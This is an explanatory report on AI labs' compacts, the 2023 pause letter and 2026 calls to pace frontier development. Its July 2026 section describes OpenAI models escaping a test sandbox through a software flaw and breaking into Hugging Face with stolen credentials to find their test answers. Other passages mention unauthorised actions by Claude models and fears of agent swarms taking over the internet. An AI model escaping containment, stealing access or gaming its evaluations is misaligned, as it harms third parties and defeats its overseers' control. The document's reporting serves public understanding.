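A month later, it is too early to expect the first annual report. OpenAI says it has committed $80 million beyond taxes in Effingham County, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students. Its agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut deliveries to the campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. These commitments give the promises in the compact some credibility, but they predate it, so they can't show that it changed anything. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reported that the power contract had won approval before a review of the site plan scheduled for 14 September.

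The most detailed document to appear since then concerns Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy plans a campus of up to 17 buildings. On 18 November Pike County (2026) issued a term sheet and asked residents to comment before officials reached a final agreement. The company would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes, in return for a 15-year exemption on each building. The total works out as follows:

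$120 million in early payments + 17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million ≈ $1.5 billion

Only the $120 million would be due even if no building operated. If SB Energy built half the campus, the county would get about half of the remainder. Another $300 million depended on a sales-tax exemption for construction materials. The two sides had not agreed on annual payments to a community foundation.

County officials proposed these terms, and SB Energy would make the payments, though publishing the draft for comment does provide openness that opponents of secret negotiations have wanted. OpenAI would be the tenant, so its compact, which covers future campuses that it both owns and operates, would not apply. The compact also doesn't cover a site in Saline, Michigan, where residents protested in July and another developer is building for Oracle and OpenAI. OpenAI could keep every promise in the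 compact and still rent computing power from sites it doesn't cover. OpenAI's policy blueprint proposes similar rules for all developers, but legislators and utility regulators would have to adopt them.

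## Demands to slow or stop AI development

Some critics want labs to slow or stop training their models. Keeping a data centre out of one town doesn't achieve this, because the lab can build elsewhere and continue training. Slowing or stopping would hurt a lab's business more than publishing a model card or amending a contract, because customers can move to a competitor whose models are still improving. No lab agreed when campaigners asked for a pause in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and their leaders asked governments for rules on the pace of development, but most of this followed break-ins by the labs' own models.

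### The six-month pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all labs to begin a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and said that point had come.

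The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover other AI research or products already on sale. According to Fortune (2023), the letter also asked governments for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and more money for safety research. More than 1,100 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

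OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported the letter. In April Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have trained nothing the letter covered for part of the six months, but if so, it had its own reasons, and outsiders could not check. No major lab announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

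Other critics of AI disliked the letter. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked together on model cards, replied with two co-authors that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability. The columnist Ezra Klein had argued that companies' business models mattered more than their speed, since a chatbot funded by advertising might learn to manipulate people even if it were developed slowly. A column reposted by Techyes called such criticisms necessary but still backed a brief pause. A pause would have done little about either complaint, because it would leave existing products alone.

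Dario Amodei raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so labs would have had no good use for the time.

### What the letter changed

The main evidence that the letter changed politics is timing. The White House pledges came within four months, and the Bletchley declaration followed in November. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed officials, and neither the pledges nor the declaration included a pause.

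Pi and colleagues class the letter among the disputes that produced little or nothing. Some labs later promised to pause under certain conditions, but then weakened those promises. Anthropic's policy had required it to stop training a model that reached a set danger threshold unless it was certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026, Semafor reported, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

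KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises. The institute organised the pause letter, so it is not neutral, but Anthropic's explanation supports what the institute says about Anthropic. In 2025 the institute organised another letter, this time opposing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but the leading labs continued their work.

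### From June to August 2026

Labs began to talk about slowing down before any of their models had caused a public emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for leading labs to slow or pause together. Quartz reported that under the proposal, several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Days later OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

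In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected only to an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into it with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

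On 28 July, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* on a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Willison later recorded 1,324 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. TheZvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

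The letter is only partly outside criticism, because Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among those who signed it. Both companies endorsed it within hours. Critics listed by The AI Daily Brief called it regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by an industry to shape its own rules, and asked why the labs did not just stop.

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general made a more specific demand in a letter to Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. They also told it to preserve documents about the break-in and protect whistleblowers.

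OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused some training. Three days later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring for break-ins during training and testing, along with stronger security. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

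### Appeals for rules, September to November

Amodei went further in mid-September, writing that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He wrote this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits with government help, and that governments then seek a global agreement. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably.

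The US government did not take up the idea. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the White House on 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

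On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have required no licence for evaluators and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The leak and the complaints almost certainly caused that promise, but it covered only one of the three points.

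In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would let the government block risky training, so it seems stronger than the leaked bill, though principles are easier to support than legal text.

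OpenAI proposed limiting what models can do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Pachocki wanted to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove that their safeguards work before each increase. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

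### Which decisions changed

Most of the items above are statements. OpenAI's request on SB 53 is a change in lobbying, and Anthropic's promised rewrite will also be one if legislators receive a new text. The table lists changes to training or release in 2026.

| Period | Decision | Recorded reason | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month | Faults its staff had found | Nothing |
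| By late July | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | Export controls | Customers lost access |
| By late July | OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access | US officials' concerns about its abilities | The restricted access |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and the abilities of its Astra model | OpenAI's account |
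| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Anthropic's account |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models again | Unexpected actions by agents on government websites | OpenAI's account |

The two changes that officials forced are the best verified. Fortune (2026) reported both, and customers could tell that they had lost access. No outsider appears to have confirmed the training pauses. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after it had ended, though its largest planned run was still on hold, and Anthropic disclosed its pause after most of the training had resumed. Neither would have met the 2023 letter's test of a public and verifiable pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*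 (Nolan, 2026), but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after disclosing its first pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki warning at about the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release in August, but outsiders do not know when it would have come out otherwise.

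### Incidents, staff and critics

The break-in explains OpenAI's first pause better than criticism does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped the riskiest research uses of its models immediately after the incident, which would be before the attorneys general wrote. OpenAI had also paused another escaped model before the public knew of that escape. The company has a reason to present its decisions as its own, but the order of events fits its account. It also did not fully meet the attorneys general's demand, since some Astra evaluations continued under tighter security.

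The July disclosures came too late to have caused Anthropic's April freeze. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the summer pause by citing the company's own incidents. Anthropic had found three of these only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Hugging Face, which detected the original attack, may therefore have influenced both labs more than any critic did.

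Staff opinion probably mattered too. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the pacing letter, though its signatories had not asked for an immediate pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Outside critics had a clearer effect on Anthropic's bill. They may also have influenced OpenAI's request to California, which came 18 days after the attorneys general's letter, but the break-in could also explain the request.

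### Concern or commercial advantage

A lab that sincerely wants to slow down may still refuse to do so alone, because it would lose customers and fall behind competitors that continued. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs as being in this position, which would explain why they ask for rules that bind everyone. The pauses weaken the argument a little, because they show that a leading lab can withstand stopping some training for a few weeks.

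Sceptics see a commercial motive. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown, which could preserve its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI was already paying for the monitoring it asked California to require, and said it used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could create a "moat" against newer companies. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. But SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so start-ups would be exempt unless legislators extended those duties to them.

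Kimura thought both motives could be present, and the public record is not enough to tell them apart. Support for a rule is better evidence of concern when the rule would burden the lab more than its competitors, or when the lab follows it before anyone else has to. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators meets the second condition, at least on paper. The calls for binding limits on development do not yet meet either condition, and because Trump opposes any slowdown, labs could make them with little risk that the federal government would soon agree.
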